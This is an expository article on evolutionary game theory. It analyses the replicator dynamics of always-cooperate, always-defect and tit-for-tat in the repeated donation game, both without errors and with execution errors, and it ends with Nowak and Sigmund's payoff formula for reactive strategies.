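# Replicator dynamics of AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat with execution errors: fixed points, bistability and long-run averages

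## The game, the three strategies and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how fixed rules of behaviour, called strategies, spread through a population when successful ones gain more offspring or imitators. Its standard model of cooperation between unrelated individuals is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times and choose each time whether to help each other. The smallest version that includes reciprocity has three strategies: always cooperate (AllC), always defect (AllD) and tit-for-tat (TFT), which copies the partner's last move. If players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, a large population may end in universal defection or cycle forever through all three strategies, and the outcome can depend on the starting mix.

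### The donation game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two separated prisoners who are each better off confessing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

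In the donation game, a special case, cooperating means paying a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0. The payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | b − c | −c |
| **Player defects** | b | 0 |

*The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) uses a gift that costs the giver 5 dollars and brings the partner 15. If both players give, each earns 10 dollars, and if only one gives, the giver loses 5 and the defector gains 15. Defecting saves a player 5 dollars whatever the partner does, but if both defect, they earn nothing instead of 10 dollars each.

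The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whether or not the partner cooperates. In a general prisoner's dilemma, the gains from defecting, T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, can differ. Up to scale, the donation game's payoffs depend only on the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals one third in Sigmund's example, so worked examples can set b = 1.

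### Repetition and the three strategies

Repeating the game is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know that the sixth round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The fifth round then cannot influence the sixth, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The usual model avoids this problem by making the number of rounds random. After each round, another follows with the continuation probability w, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). In Sigmund's example, an experimenter rolls a die after each round and stops on a six, which gives w = 5/6 and an average of six rounds. In the limiting case w = 1, the game never ends and total payoffs grow without bound, so theorists use the average payoff per round instead.

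Two probabilities describe each of the three strategies, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. AllC is (1, 1), AllD is (0, 0) and TFT is (1, 0). In the first round, when there is no previous move to copy, TFT cooperates. TFT became famous by winning two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and matched every program against every other. A TFT player never finishes a match ahead of its partner, because it can at most draw level after being exploited. TFT won on total score, by earning well with many different partners.

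### The dispute over tit-for-tat's stability

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton claimed that TFT can hold a population against newcomers as well as win a tournament. They argued that it is evolutionarily stable if w is large enough. Two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each on average. An AllD player who meets a TFT player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the defector does no better than the TFT players as long as w ≥ c/b. In Sigmund's 5-for-15 game, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough.

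The biologist John Maynard Smith had himself given "evolutionarily stable" a stricter meaning than this. A strategy X is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. First, X must be a best reply to itself, meaning that no other strategy earns more against X than X does. Second, if another strategy Y earns just as much against X, then X must earn strictly more against Y than Y earns against itself. Without the second condition, Y could become more common by chance, with no payoff disadvantage to hold it back.

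Maynard Smith accepted the 1981 claim that TFT is evolutionarily stable in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), yet an appendix to the same book contains a counterexample, Y = AllC. Against a TFT player, AllC and TFT both produce cooperation in every round and earn the same. They also earn the same against an AllC player, so the second condition fails and TFT is not evolutionarily stable. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, retell the episode and argue that the point matters because once enough unconditional cooperators have drifted in, defectors can exploit them and take over.

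Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein made the objection in a 1984 commentary on an article by Maynard Smith, and they added a second one. Real players make mistakes, and one wrong move between two TFT players can set off a long run of retaliation that lowers both their payoffs. Axelrod and Hamilton had also seen this danger. Mistakes bear on the first objection too, because without them AllC and TFT tie and only chance changes their proportions. With mistakes, one of the two does better, and which one depends on who else is in the population.

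### Slips and misreadings

An execution error is a move that comes out opposite to the one the player intended. Below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the first of two TFT players slips in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First TFT player** | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D |
| **Second TFT player** | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 3, each copies what the other did in round 2, so the second player defects and the first cooperates. They keep alternating in this way. Over any two consecutive rounds, each player gains b once and loses c once, for a net payoff of b − c, half of what steady cooperation would have given.

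Only another slip can end the alternation, and it can lead to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If the first player intends to defect in round 4 but cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated, and mutual cooperation resumes. If the second player's intended cooperation fails in that round instead, both have defected, and they keep defecting until another slip. Because the two kinds of slip have very different effects, Brandt and Sigmund give them separate probabilities. An intended cooperation fails with probability ε and an intended defection with probability kε, so both fail equally often when k = 1.

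An AllC player and a TFT player recover from a mistake much faster than two TFT players do. If the AllC player defects by mistake, the TFT player defects in the next round, then returns to cooperation because the AllC player cooperated in that round. If the TFT player defects by mistake, the AllC player keeps cooperating.

In a perception error, the partner cooperates but the player records a defection. Between two TFT players, this has much the same effect as an execution error, since the misled player defects in the next round and the alternation begins. However, the players now disagree about what happened, which they don't after an execution error. Perception errors also don't change how AllC and AllD players act, because neither strategy depends on the partner's moves, whereas execution errors can affect all three strategies.

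*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a strategy that recovers from execution errors but not from misread moves. Contrite tit-for-tat, a more elaborate relative of TFT, keeps track of whether each player is in good standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing, and one who defects in answer to such a defection keeps it. When one of two contrite players defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round and accepts the partner's retaliation, and then both cooperate again. When one of them misreads a move, the two players disagree about who is the offender, neither gives way, and the feud continues as it does under TFT. A result about one kind of error therefore need not hold for the other. The three-strategy analyses below all concern execution errors.

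### The replicator equation

The definition of evolutionary stability tests one strategy against one rare intruder. It gives no account of what happens when AllC, AllD and TFT are all common at once, and for that one needs an equation of motion. Let x, y and z be the population shares of AllC, AllD and TFT, so that x + y + z = 1. The population is large and well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone. A strategy's expected payoff is then the average of its payoffs against the three strategies, weighted by their shares. Write P₁, P₂ and P₃ for the expected payoffs of AllC, AllD and TFT, and P̄ = xP₁ + yP₂ + zP₃ for the population average. The replicator equation is the system

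dx/dt = x(P₁ − P̄)

dy/dt = y(P₂ − P̄)

dz/dt = z(P₃ − P̄)

Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983.

The replicator equation has two common readings. In the biological reading, payoff is reproductive success and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. If the number of AllC players grows at rate P₁ and the whole population at rate P̄, the AllC share grows at rate P₁ − P̄. In the social reading, a fixed set of players imitate one another. From time to time, a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other player and, if the other earns more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. The net flow from AllD to AllC is then xy(P₁ − P₂), and the net flow from TFT to AllC is xz(P₁ − P₃). Their sum is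 x[(y + z)P₁ − yP₂ − zP₃]. Since y + z = 1 − x, the bracket equals P₁ − P̄, which again gives the replicator equation.

The proportionality matters because, as Sigmund points out, if players always copied anyone who earned more, however small the gap, the rates would jump wherever two payoffs cross, giving a different equation. Whether strategies spread by inheritance or imitation, a strategy with share zero stays at zero, because there is nobody to inherit it from or imitate. New strategies enter only through mutation or experiment, which the basic equation leaves out.

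Because the three shares sum to 1, a triangle can display every population. Each corner represents a population with only one strategy, each edge a mix of two, and the centre equal thirds. AllC and AllD are at the ends of the base and TFT is at the top, so a point's height is proportional to z, and populations with the same share of TFT lie on a horizontal line. A solution of the replicator equation traces a path, or orbit, through the triangle. A path that starts on an edge stays on it, and one that starts inside cannot reach an edge in finite time, though it may come arbitrarily close.

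### Adding a constant to a column

Adding the same number to every entry of a column leaves the replicator equation unchanged, which makes payoff tables with errors easier to handle. If we add m to all three entries of the AllD column, which holds what each strategy earns against a defector, then P₁, P₂ and P₃ all rise by my, because everyone meets a defector with probability y. The average P̄ rises by my(x + y + z), which is also my, since the frequencies sum to 1. The differences P₁ − P̄, P₂ − P̄ and P₃ − P̄ therefore stay the same, and payoffs enter the equation only through these differences. The same holds for the other two columns, and the constants can differ between columns.

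The one-shot donation game shows how much this saves. Subtract b − c from the first column:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 0 | −c |
| **Defector** | c | 0 |

The benefit b no longer appears in the payoffs. If s is the share of cooperators, a cooperator now earns −c(1 − s) and a defector earns cs, so a cooperator earns c less than a defector at every s. The replicator equation becomes ds/dt = −cs(1 − s), and cooperation dies out from any starting mix of the two.

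Multiplying the whole table by a positive number also leaves the population's path unchanged and affects only how fast the population moves along it. Neither operation preserves average payoffs, so a population's welfare has to be calculated from the original table. There, a population of cooperators earns b − c per head and a population of defectors earns nothing, while in the simplified table both earn zero.

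### Fixed points and stability

A fixed point is a population mix at which no strategy's share changes. This requires every strategy present to earn the same payoff. All three corners of the triangle are fixed points because a population with only one strategy has no other strategy to copy.

A fixed point is a Nash equilibrium if no absent strategy would earn more than the population average, so that a player facing this population cannot gain by switching. In the one-shot donation game, universal cooperation is a fixed point but not a Nash equilibrium, because a single defector would earn more than everyone else. Universal defection is both a fixed point and a Nash equilibrium.

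A fixed point is stable if populations that start close enough to it remain close. If nearby populations also converge to the point, it is an attractor, and its basin is the set of all starting points that converge to it. If they stay near without converging, the point is neutrally stable. A closed cycle can also be an attractor if neighbouring paths spiral towards it. Every stable fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is stable. Sigmund's book includes a counterexample, a game with three Nash equilibria.

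In that game, two players who both choose the first of two strategies earn 2 each, and two who both choose the second earn 1 each. If their choices differ, the one who chose the first loses 1,000 and the other gets nothing. Both pure populations are attractors, so the game is bistable and the outcome depends on the starting point. The two strategies earn the same when the first strategy's share is 1001/1003, or about 99.8 per cent. That mix is also a Nash equilibrium, but an unstable one. If the first strategy's share starts below that level, the second strategy takes over. Everyone is better off when all use the first strategy, but a population reaches that state only if the first strategy's share starts above 99.8 per cent. A population starting at random may therefore hardly ever reach an equilibrium, even a stable one that is better for everybody.

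Rock-paper-scissors in which the loser pays the winner one dollar is the standard example of neutral stability. The product of the three shares stays constant, so each path is a closed loop around the point where all three shares are one third. A population on a small loop stays on it, and a push moves it to another loop, with no tendency to return. If a win brings slightly more than a loss costs, the paths instead spiral inward and the centre becomes an attractor, while if it brings slightly less, they spiral outward towards the edges.

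### The main analyses of the three-strategy system

Martin Nowak and Sigmund applied these methods to the repeated game in *Game-dynamical aspects of the prisoner's dilemma* (1989). In *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1990), they derived a general payoff formula for players who cooperate with one probability after a cooperation and another after a defection. This class includes AllC, AllD and TFT players who make execution errors. Brandt and Sigmund applied the formula to these three strategies, with separate error probabilities ε and kε and any continuation probability w, and compared the results with indirect reciprocity, where a third party returns the favour. In *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017) studied the infinitely repeated game with one error probability for all moves. They examined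 how its equations behave when time is reversed, then added mutation. Their game is Brandt and Sigmund's with w = 1 and k = 1, so the two derivations can be checked against each other in that case.

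## The dynamics when nobody makes mistakes

Without mistakes, both players make the same move throughout in every pairing except that of AllD and TFT. There, the defector gains b in the first round, the TFT player loses c, and neither gets anything afterwards. Dividing by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), turns these totals into b(1 − w) and −c(1 − w) per round. For w below 1, the average payoffs per round to the player who picks the row are:

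| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | b − c | −c | b − c |
| **AllD** | b | 0 | b(1 − w) |
| **TFT** | b − c | −c(1 − w) | b − c |

Since constants can be added to columns freely, we can subtract AllD's payoff from every entry in each column. AllD then earns zero in any population, and Brandt and Sigmund obtain

P₁ = wbz − c

P₂ = 0

P₃ = P₁ + wcy

AllC does better than AllD only if the share of TFT players exceeds c/(wb), because only TFT players withhold help from defectors. TFT does better than AllC whenever there are any defectors (P₃ > P₁ if y > 0), because it helps a defector only once. The error-free game therefore has no interior fixed point, since all three payoffs would have to be equal there. Everything below assumes that w > c/b, so that a population of TFT players can keep defectors out.

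### Round the edges of the triangle

On the edge without TFT, defection takes over as in the one-shot game, since neither strategy reacts to what the partner does.

On the AllD–TFT edge, it helps to compare the two strategies over a whole match. In the first round both receive b from a TFT partner and nothing from an AllD partner, but the TFT player also pays c. After that there are w/(1 − w) further rounds on average. Two TFT players earn b − c each in every one of them, while the other pairings on this edge earn nothing. TFT therefore comes out ahead if z(b − c)w/(1 − w) is larger than c, which means that z must exceed

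ẑ = (1 − w)c / (w(b − c))

The edge between TFT and AllD is bistable, with an unstable fixed point at a TFT share of ẑ. TFT takes over if its share starts above ẑ, and AllD takes over if it starts below. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, ẑ is 0.111 at w = 0.9, when a match lasts ten rounds on average, and 0.0101 at w = 0.99, when it lasts a hundred. Sigmund's 2010 book notes that TFT has the larger basin of attraction on this edge if w > 2c/(b + c), where the right-hand side is 2/3 in this example.

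A lone TFT player in a large population of defectors loses c to each opponent and gains nothing. A large enough group of TFT players can still spread, because their few meetings with each other more than make up for their losses to the defectors (Sigmund 1998, *The Social Life of Automata*). In a population of 1,000, this requires more than 111 TFT players at w = 0.9 and more than 10 at w = 0.99.

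On the AllC–TFT edge, everybody cooperates in every round and earns b − c whatever the mix, so every point is a fixed point. A point is a Nash equilibrium if z is at least c/(wb), because a newly arrived defector then earns no more than the cooperators do. If z is lower, a defector earns more than everyone else.

### The line that divides the triangle

When all three strategies are present, inserting the payoffs into the replicator equation gives the TFT share a simple equation of motion:

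dz/dt = yz[w(b − c)z − (1 − w)c]

The bracket is zero at z = ẑ, the threshold from the AllD–TFT edge. Its sign does not depend on how the rest of the population divides between AllC and AllD. The horizontal line z = ẑ is therefore a separatrix. Below it, the TFT share falls, AllC loses ground to AllD, and the population ends in universal defection. Above it, the TFT share rises for as long as any defectors remain, and the population ends somewhere on the AllC–TFT edge. A population exactly on the line moves along it, away from AllC, to the unstable fixed point on the AllD–TFT edge. (The caption to the phase portrait in Sigmund's book puts the dividing line at c/(wb), but the equations in the text give ẑ.)

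The part of the triangle above the line is a smaller triangle of the same shape, with (1 − ẑ)² of the whole triangle's area. For b = 1 and c = 0.5, about 21 per cent of starting points lead to universal defection at w = 0.9, and about 2 per cent at w = 0.99.

### What happens when a few defectors arrive

Now suppose that a population of AllC and TFT players has no defectors, and a small number of them enter. Two levels of z matter, ẑ and c/(wb). With b = 1 and c = 0.5 they are:

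| w | Average number of rounds | ẑ | c/(wb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0101 | 0.505 |

If z is above c/(wb), the defectors earn less than average from the start, and their share falls toward zero. If z is below ẑ, they take over.

Between the two levels, the defectors first multiply and then die out. At first they earn more than average because there are many AllC players to exploit. But AllC players lose more to them than TFT players do, so the AllC share shrinks and the TFT share grows. Eventually the defectors meet mostly TFT players, earn less than average and vanish. Brandt and Sigmund call their temporary success a Pyrrhic victory.

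One can work out how far such an episode goes, because Brandt and Sigmund found a quantity that stays constant along every path:

V = x^((1−w)/w) · z^(−1/w) · [w(b − c)z − (1 − w)c]

For b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, this means that x(z − 1/9)⁹/z¹⁰ does not change. If a handful of defectors enter at different points in the middle zone, the results are:

| TFT share when defectors enter | Highest share AllD reaches | TFT share after AllD has vanished |
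|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The fewer TFT players there are at the start, the more the defectors spread, and the more thoroughly they eliminate the AllC players they depend on. In the last row, defectors peak at almost two thirds of the population, yet 99 per cent of the final population plays TFT. If the initial share of TFT had been slightly lower, below 0.111, the population would have ended in universal defection.

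### Why rare invasions are more dangerous

In the replicator equation, a population on the defector-free edge stays where it is. A finite population moves along the edge by chance (neutral drift), and selection does not counter a fall in the TFT share until defectors appear.

Brandt and Sigmund conclude from this that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough. Suppose that the TFT share z starts in the safe zone above c/(wb). Defectors can take over only after drift has carried z down through the middle zone, which takes time. Any defectors who arrive during the crossing fail, and their failure lifts z back above c/(wb). If defectors arrive often, z hardly ever gets all the way through. If they arrive rarely, z may cross the whole middle zone undisturbed, and the next few defectors then meet too few TFT players to stop them.

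Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, had made the same argument about a model in which people help those who have helped others. Unlike TFT players, their discriminating players base their decisions on how a partner has treated third parties. Even so, when each player has exactly two rounds, the replicator equation is identical to that of AllC, AllD and TFT with w = 1/2. Drift then has to cross a stretch of width c(b − 2c)/(b(b − c)). For general w, the width is c(wb − c)/(wb(b − c)), so the stretch is wider in longer games. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the width is 0.17 at w = 0.6 and 0.44 at w = 0.9.

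The logic is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't specify how often new defectors must appear. That depends on how fast the population drifts, and the replicator equation doesn't include drift. Brandt and Sigmund also assume that new defectors are too rare to act as a steady force on the population.

Simulations confirm that drift can undo cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a population of 20 players who imitate each other and, with probability 0.001, switch to a random strategy. The population spent much of its time on the AllC–TFT edge, but when chance made AllC common enough, AllD could invade. They did not vary the switching rate in that comparison, so it does not test the claim about rare and frequent invasions.

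Other strategies share this weakness with TFT. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe the route from TFT through AllC to AllD as an indirect invasion, in which a harmless strategy enters first and allows in another that could not have invaded alone. They explain that if the set of possible strategies is unrestricted and the game is long enough, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly. Replacing TFT with a cleverer strategy can make an indirect invasion take more steps or become less likely, but cannot rule it out.

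### The endless game

As w approaches 1, ẑ falls to zero and the separatrix merges with the bottom edge of the triangle. The loss that a TFT player suffers in the first round has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds, so on the AllD–TFT edge, TFT earns more than AllD whenever TFT's share is positive.

Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this case with Axelrod's tournament payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs do not form a donation game, but the dynamics are qualitatively the same. The AllD corner becomes a saddle point, which paths approach along the AllC edge and leave towards TFT. From almost every starting point, the population ends in a mix of AllC and TFT, in proportions that depend on where it began.

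In the donation game, the final TFT share is at least c/b. The middle zone therefore still exists when the game becomes endless. It stretches from zero to c/b, and defectors who enter there still increase for a while before they disappear. The population can also be very slow to leave defection, because near the AllD corner the TFT share z grows at a rate of roughly (b − c)z². When TFT is ten times rarer, it grows a hundred times more slowly.

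This optimistic result depends on ignoring the first round. With w = 0.99, TFT players need to make up only about 1 per cent of a population of defectors to spread, but below that threshold the population returns to universal defection.

### Why a whole line of fixed points is fragile

The points on the AllC–TFT edge are fixed because AllC and TFT earn exactly the same payoff there. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and nobody on this edge ever defects. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, note that connected sets of equilibria like this one are typical of models of learning in games. The equilibria in a set differ in what players would do in situations that never arise. Binmore and Samuelson argue that the set's stability can depend critically on small disturbances that the model leaves out.

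For example, take b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, and suppose that TFT players earn 0.01 less per round than the table gives. On the AllD–TFT edge, TFT's advantage over AllD falls from 0.45z − 0.05 to 0.45z − 0.06. The threshold moves from 0.111 to 0.133, but the edge is still bistable. On the AllC–TFT edge, TFT's advantage over AllC falls from zero to −0.01 at every point. All the fixed points between the two corners vanish, and the population moves steadily towards AllC.

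A smaller disadvantage slows this decline but does not change where it ends. With a payoff difference of 0.01, the TFT share takes about 440 units of time to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, and with a difference of 0.001 it takes about 4,400. Toupo and colleagues call the line of fixed points "structurally unstable" because arbitrarily small extra terms in the equations can replace it with something qualitatively different.

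What replaces the line of fixed points depends on which strategy the extra effect favours, and at which frequencies. A constant cost of playing TFT sends the population to the AllC corner, as in the example. An effect that always favoured TFT would send it to the TFT corner. If the effect favours TFT where TFT is rare and AllC where TFT is common, a single stable mix of the two remains. Execution errors have this last effect. In the endless game, even a vanishingly small error rate removes the line, because two TFT players earn b − c per round only if the error rate is exactly zero, as Baek and colleagues note.

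## How errors change the payoffs

If 1 per cent of moves go wrong in the endless game, two AllC players lose 1 per cent of their payoff, while two TFT players lose half of theirs. AllC therefore does better than TFT wherever TFT is common, and the tie between them that produced the line of fixed points disappears. The payoffs are easiest to derive in the symmetric case, where the game never ends and intended cooperation and intended defection each fail with the same probability ε < 1/2.

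Over a long match of the donation game, a player's average payoff per round is b times the partner's cooperation rate minus c times the player's own rate. It doesn't matter whether the two players cooperate in the same rounds. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) calls a game "additive" if its payoff is the sum of a part that depends on one's own move and a part that depends on the partner's. The nine payoffs therefore follow from how often each strategy cooperates against each of the three, including itself.

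### How often each strategy cooperates

An AllC player cooperates at rate 1 − ε and an AllD player at rate ε, whoever the partner is. A TFT player's rate depends on the partner. Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability p. In the next round, the TFT player intends to cooperate with probability p and succeeds with probability 1 − ε. With probability 1 − p, the TFT player intends to defect, but still cooperates by mistake with probability ε. The total is

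p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Against AllC, p is 1 − ε, so a TFT player cooperates at rate (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε + 2ε². The first term is the probability that neither player slips. The second is the probability that both do, in which case the TFT player means to punish the AllC player's slip but cooperates by mistake. Against AllD, p is ε and the rate is 2ε(1 − ε), the probability that exactly one of the two slips. At ε = 0.01, the rates are 0.9802 against AllC and 0.0198 against AllD.

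When two TFT players meet, both cooperate at the same long-run rate p, which must satisfy

p = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This simplifies to 2εp = ε, so p = 1/2 for every positive ε. If ε is zero, the equation reduces to p = p, which any rate satisfies, and the first moves determine the rate.

### Why the rate is one half however rare errors are

A TFT player's move in round 100 is a copy of the partner's move in round 99, which is itself a copy of the first player's move in round 98, and so on back to round 1. Each copy has a chance ε of coming out reversed. The first move is an intended cooperation, so the move in round n is cooperative if the number of slips along the chain is even. The probability of this is

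1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2

The second term measures how much of the original good intention is left, and it shrinks by the same factor every round. The chance that a TFT player cooperates with another TFT player is:

| Round | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If errors are ten times rarer, the decline takes about ten times as long but ends at the same level. The average payoff in an infinitely repeated game depends only on that final level, however long the decline takes. Two TFT players therefore earn (b − c)/2 per round for every positive ε, compared with b − c when ε = 0.

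The same figure follows from how long two TFT players spend in steady cooperation, in steady defection and in alternation, where one cooperates while the other defects and they swap moves each round. A slip by either player turns steady cooperation or steady defection into alternation, with a probability of about 2ε per round. During alternation, a slip leads to steady cooperation or to steady defection, with a probability of about ε each per round.

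The pair spends a quarter of the rounds in steady cooperation, a quarter in steady defection and half alternating, because these are the shares at which transitions into and out of each pattern balance. A lower error rate slows all these transitions in the same proportion, so the shares don't change.

Steady cooperation yields b − c and steady defection yields 0. The pair spends equal time in these two patterns, so the average over all three equals the payoff of alternation alone.

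### The nine payoffs

Multiplying the cooperation rates by b and c gives the average payoffs per round in the symmetric case:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | (b − c)(1 − ε) | bε − c(1 − ε) | b(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) − c(1 − ε) |
| **AllD** | b(1 − ε) − cε | (b − c)ε | 2bε(1 − ε) − cε |
| **TFT** | b(1 − ε) − c(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | bε − 2cε(1 − ε) | (b − c)/2 |

With b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, they are:

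| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 0.4950 | −0.4850 | 0.4852 |
| **AllD** | 0.9850 | 0.0050 | 0.0148 |
| **TFT** | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.2500 |

### Who can invade whom

A few newcomers in a large population meet almost only residents, so comparing the payoffs in the residents' column shows whether the newcomers will spread.

In a population of AllC players, each player earns 0.4950. AllD earns almost twice as much and can invade easily. TFT can invade too, but its advantage is only 0.0049. TFT gains this advantage because it retaliates when an AllC player defects by mistake, and each retaliation saves it c.

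In a population of AllD players, residents earn 0.0050, and neither of the other strategies can invade. AllC earns far less than the residents. TFT earns 0.0049 less than they do, because it reciprocates their accidental cooperation. This gap is the same size as TFT's advantage over AllC in a population of AllC players. Both equal cε(1 − 2ε), the cost of the additional cooperative moves that TFT makes in the AllD population and AllC makes in the AllC population.

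Sigmund tabulates the payoffs in the limit as ε goes to zero, where this gap closes, and concludes that TFT can overcome AllD. At any positive error rate, a very small group of TFT players fails, but in this example the group needs to make up only about 2 per cent of the population to succeed.

In a population of TFT players, residents earn 0.2500. AllD earns 0.0148, so it cannot invade. AllC earns 0.4852, almost twice the residents' payoff, so it invades quickly.

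One can see why from what a TFT partner gives back. If a player cooperates at rate s, a TFT partner cooperates at rate ε + (1 − 2ε)s, so the player earns

bε + [b(1 − 2ε) − c]s

In the example this is 0.01 + 0.48s. Substituting s = 0.99 for AllC, 0.01 for AllD and 0.5 for TFT gives the last column. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the same trade-off for any partner who reacts to the last move. They measure reciprocity as the partner's probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus the probability after a defection. Extra cooperation costs c per move and brings back b times the reciprocity, so it raises a player's payoff when reciprocity exceeds c/b. For TFT with errors, reciprocity is 1 − 2ε, or 0.98 in the example, well above the c/b of 0.5.

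TFT's payoff in this column is halfway between those of AllC and AllD because it cooperates half the time. Lesigang and colleagues prove more generally that any such reactive strategy's payoff against itself is a weighted average of what AllC and AllD earn against it. A strategy that ends up both cooperating and defecting against itself can therefore be a Nash equilibrium only if AllC and AllD do equally well against it. For TFT with symmetric errors, this requires b(1 − 2ε) = c.

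In all other cases, AllC can invade a TFT population if c is below b(1 − 2ε), as in the example, and AllD can invade if c is higher. With b = 1, c = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, AllD earns 0.0099 against TFT, while TFT earns 0.0050 and AllC 0.0001. TFT cannot keep defectors out when c is this high, so from here on c is below b(1 − 2ε) in the symmetric case.

### The Markov chain behind the payoffs

Baek and colleagues obtain the same nine payoffs by a method that also works for strategies with more complicated rules. Each round has one of four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, where the first letter is the first player's move. The two strategies and the error rate determine the probability of moving from each outcome to each of the others. A process of this kind, in which only the present state affects the next one, is a Markov chain. For two TFT players with ε = 0.01, the probabilities are:

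| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| **CD** | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **DC** | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| **DD** | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

After CD, for example, the first player intends to defect and the second to cooperate. If neither makes an error, which happens with probability 0.99², the next outcome is DC. If both do, it is CD again.

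The long-run shares of the four outcomes are those that another round leaves unchanged. Every row and every column of this table adds up to 1, so if each outcome has probability one quarter, it keeps that probability in the next round. The first player's average payoff is therefore the mean of b − c, −c, b and 0, which is again (b − c)/2.

With any positive error rate, a match has only one set of long-run shares, and the first moves do not affect it, as Sun, Su and Wang (2025) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. Without errors, the match settles into a fixed cycle of moves, and the first moves can affect which cycle it is.

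Sun and colleagues also find that what evolves changes abruptly once errors are possible. They studied imitation on networks, where payoffs only slightly affected who was imitated, and included all deterministic strategies that react to the partner's last move. According to their formula, on a network where cooperation in the one-shot game requires b to be more than 10 times c, endless repetition without errors lowers this threshold to 3.4, but any positive error rate raises it back to 10. Their populations are finite and their set of strategies is larger, so these thresholds do not apply to the three-strategy replicator equation. Still, their results show that the error-free game can be a poor guide to the game with rare errors.

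Sigmund proves that when strategies react only to the partner's last move, the two players' moves in the same round are statistically independent, which simplifies the chain further. For two TFT players, this follows from the copying. The first player's move in round 10 copies the second player's move in round 9, which copies the first player's move in round 8, and so on. The second player's move in round 10 traces back through the other half of the moves, so no slip affects both.

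Because the players' moves in each round are independent, we can calculate payoffs in any prisoner's dilemma, not just additive ones. Two TFT players with symmetric errors earn an average of (R + S + T + P)/4 per round. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), that is 2.25, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### The general formula for reactive strategies

The formula that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1990 makes it unnecessary to work out a new chain for every pair. A reactive strategy has three numbers: f, the probability of cooperating in the first round, and p and q, the probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Let r = p − q and a = (1 − w)f + wq, and mark the partner's numbers with a dash. The player's average payoff per round is

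[b(a′ + wr′a) − c(a + wra′)] / (1 − w²rr′)

In an endless game, w is 1 and a is simply q, so the first-round probability f drops out.

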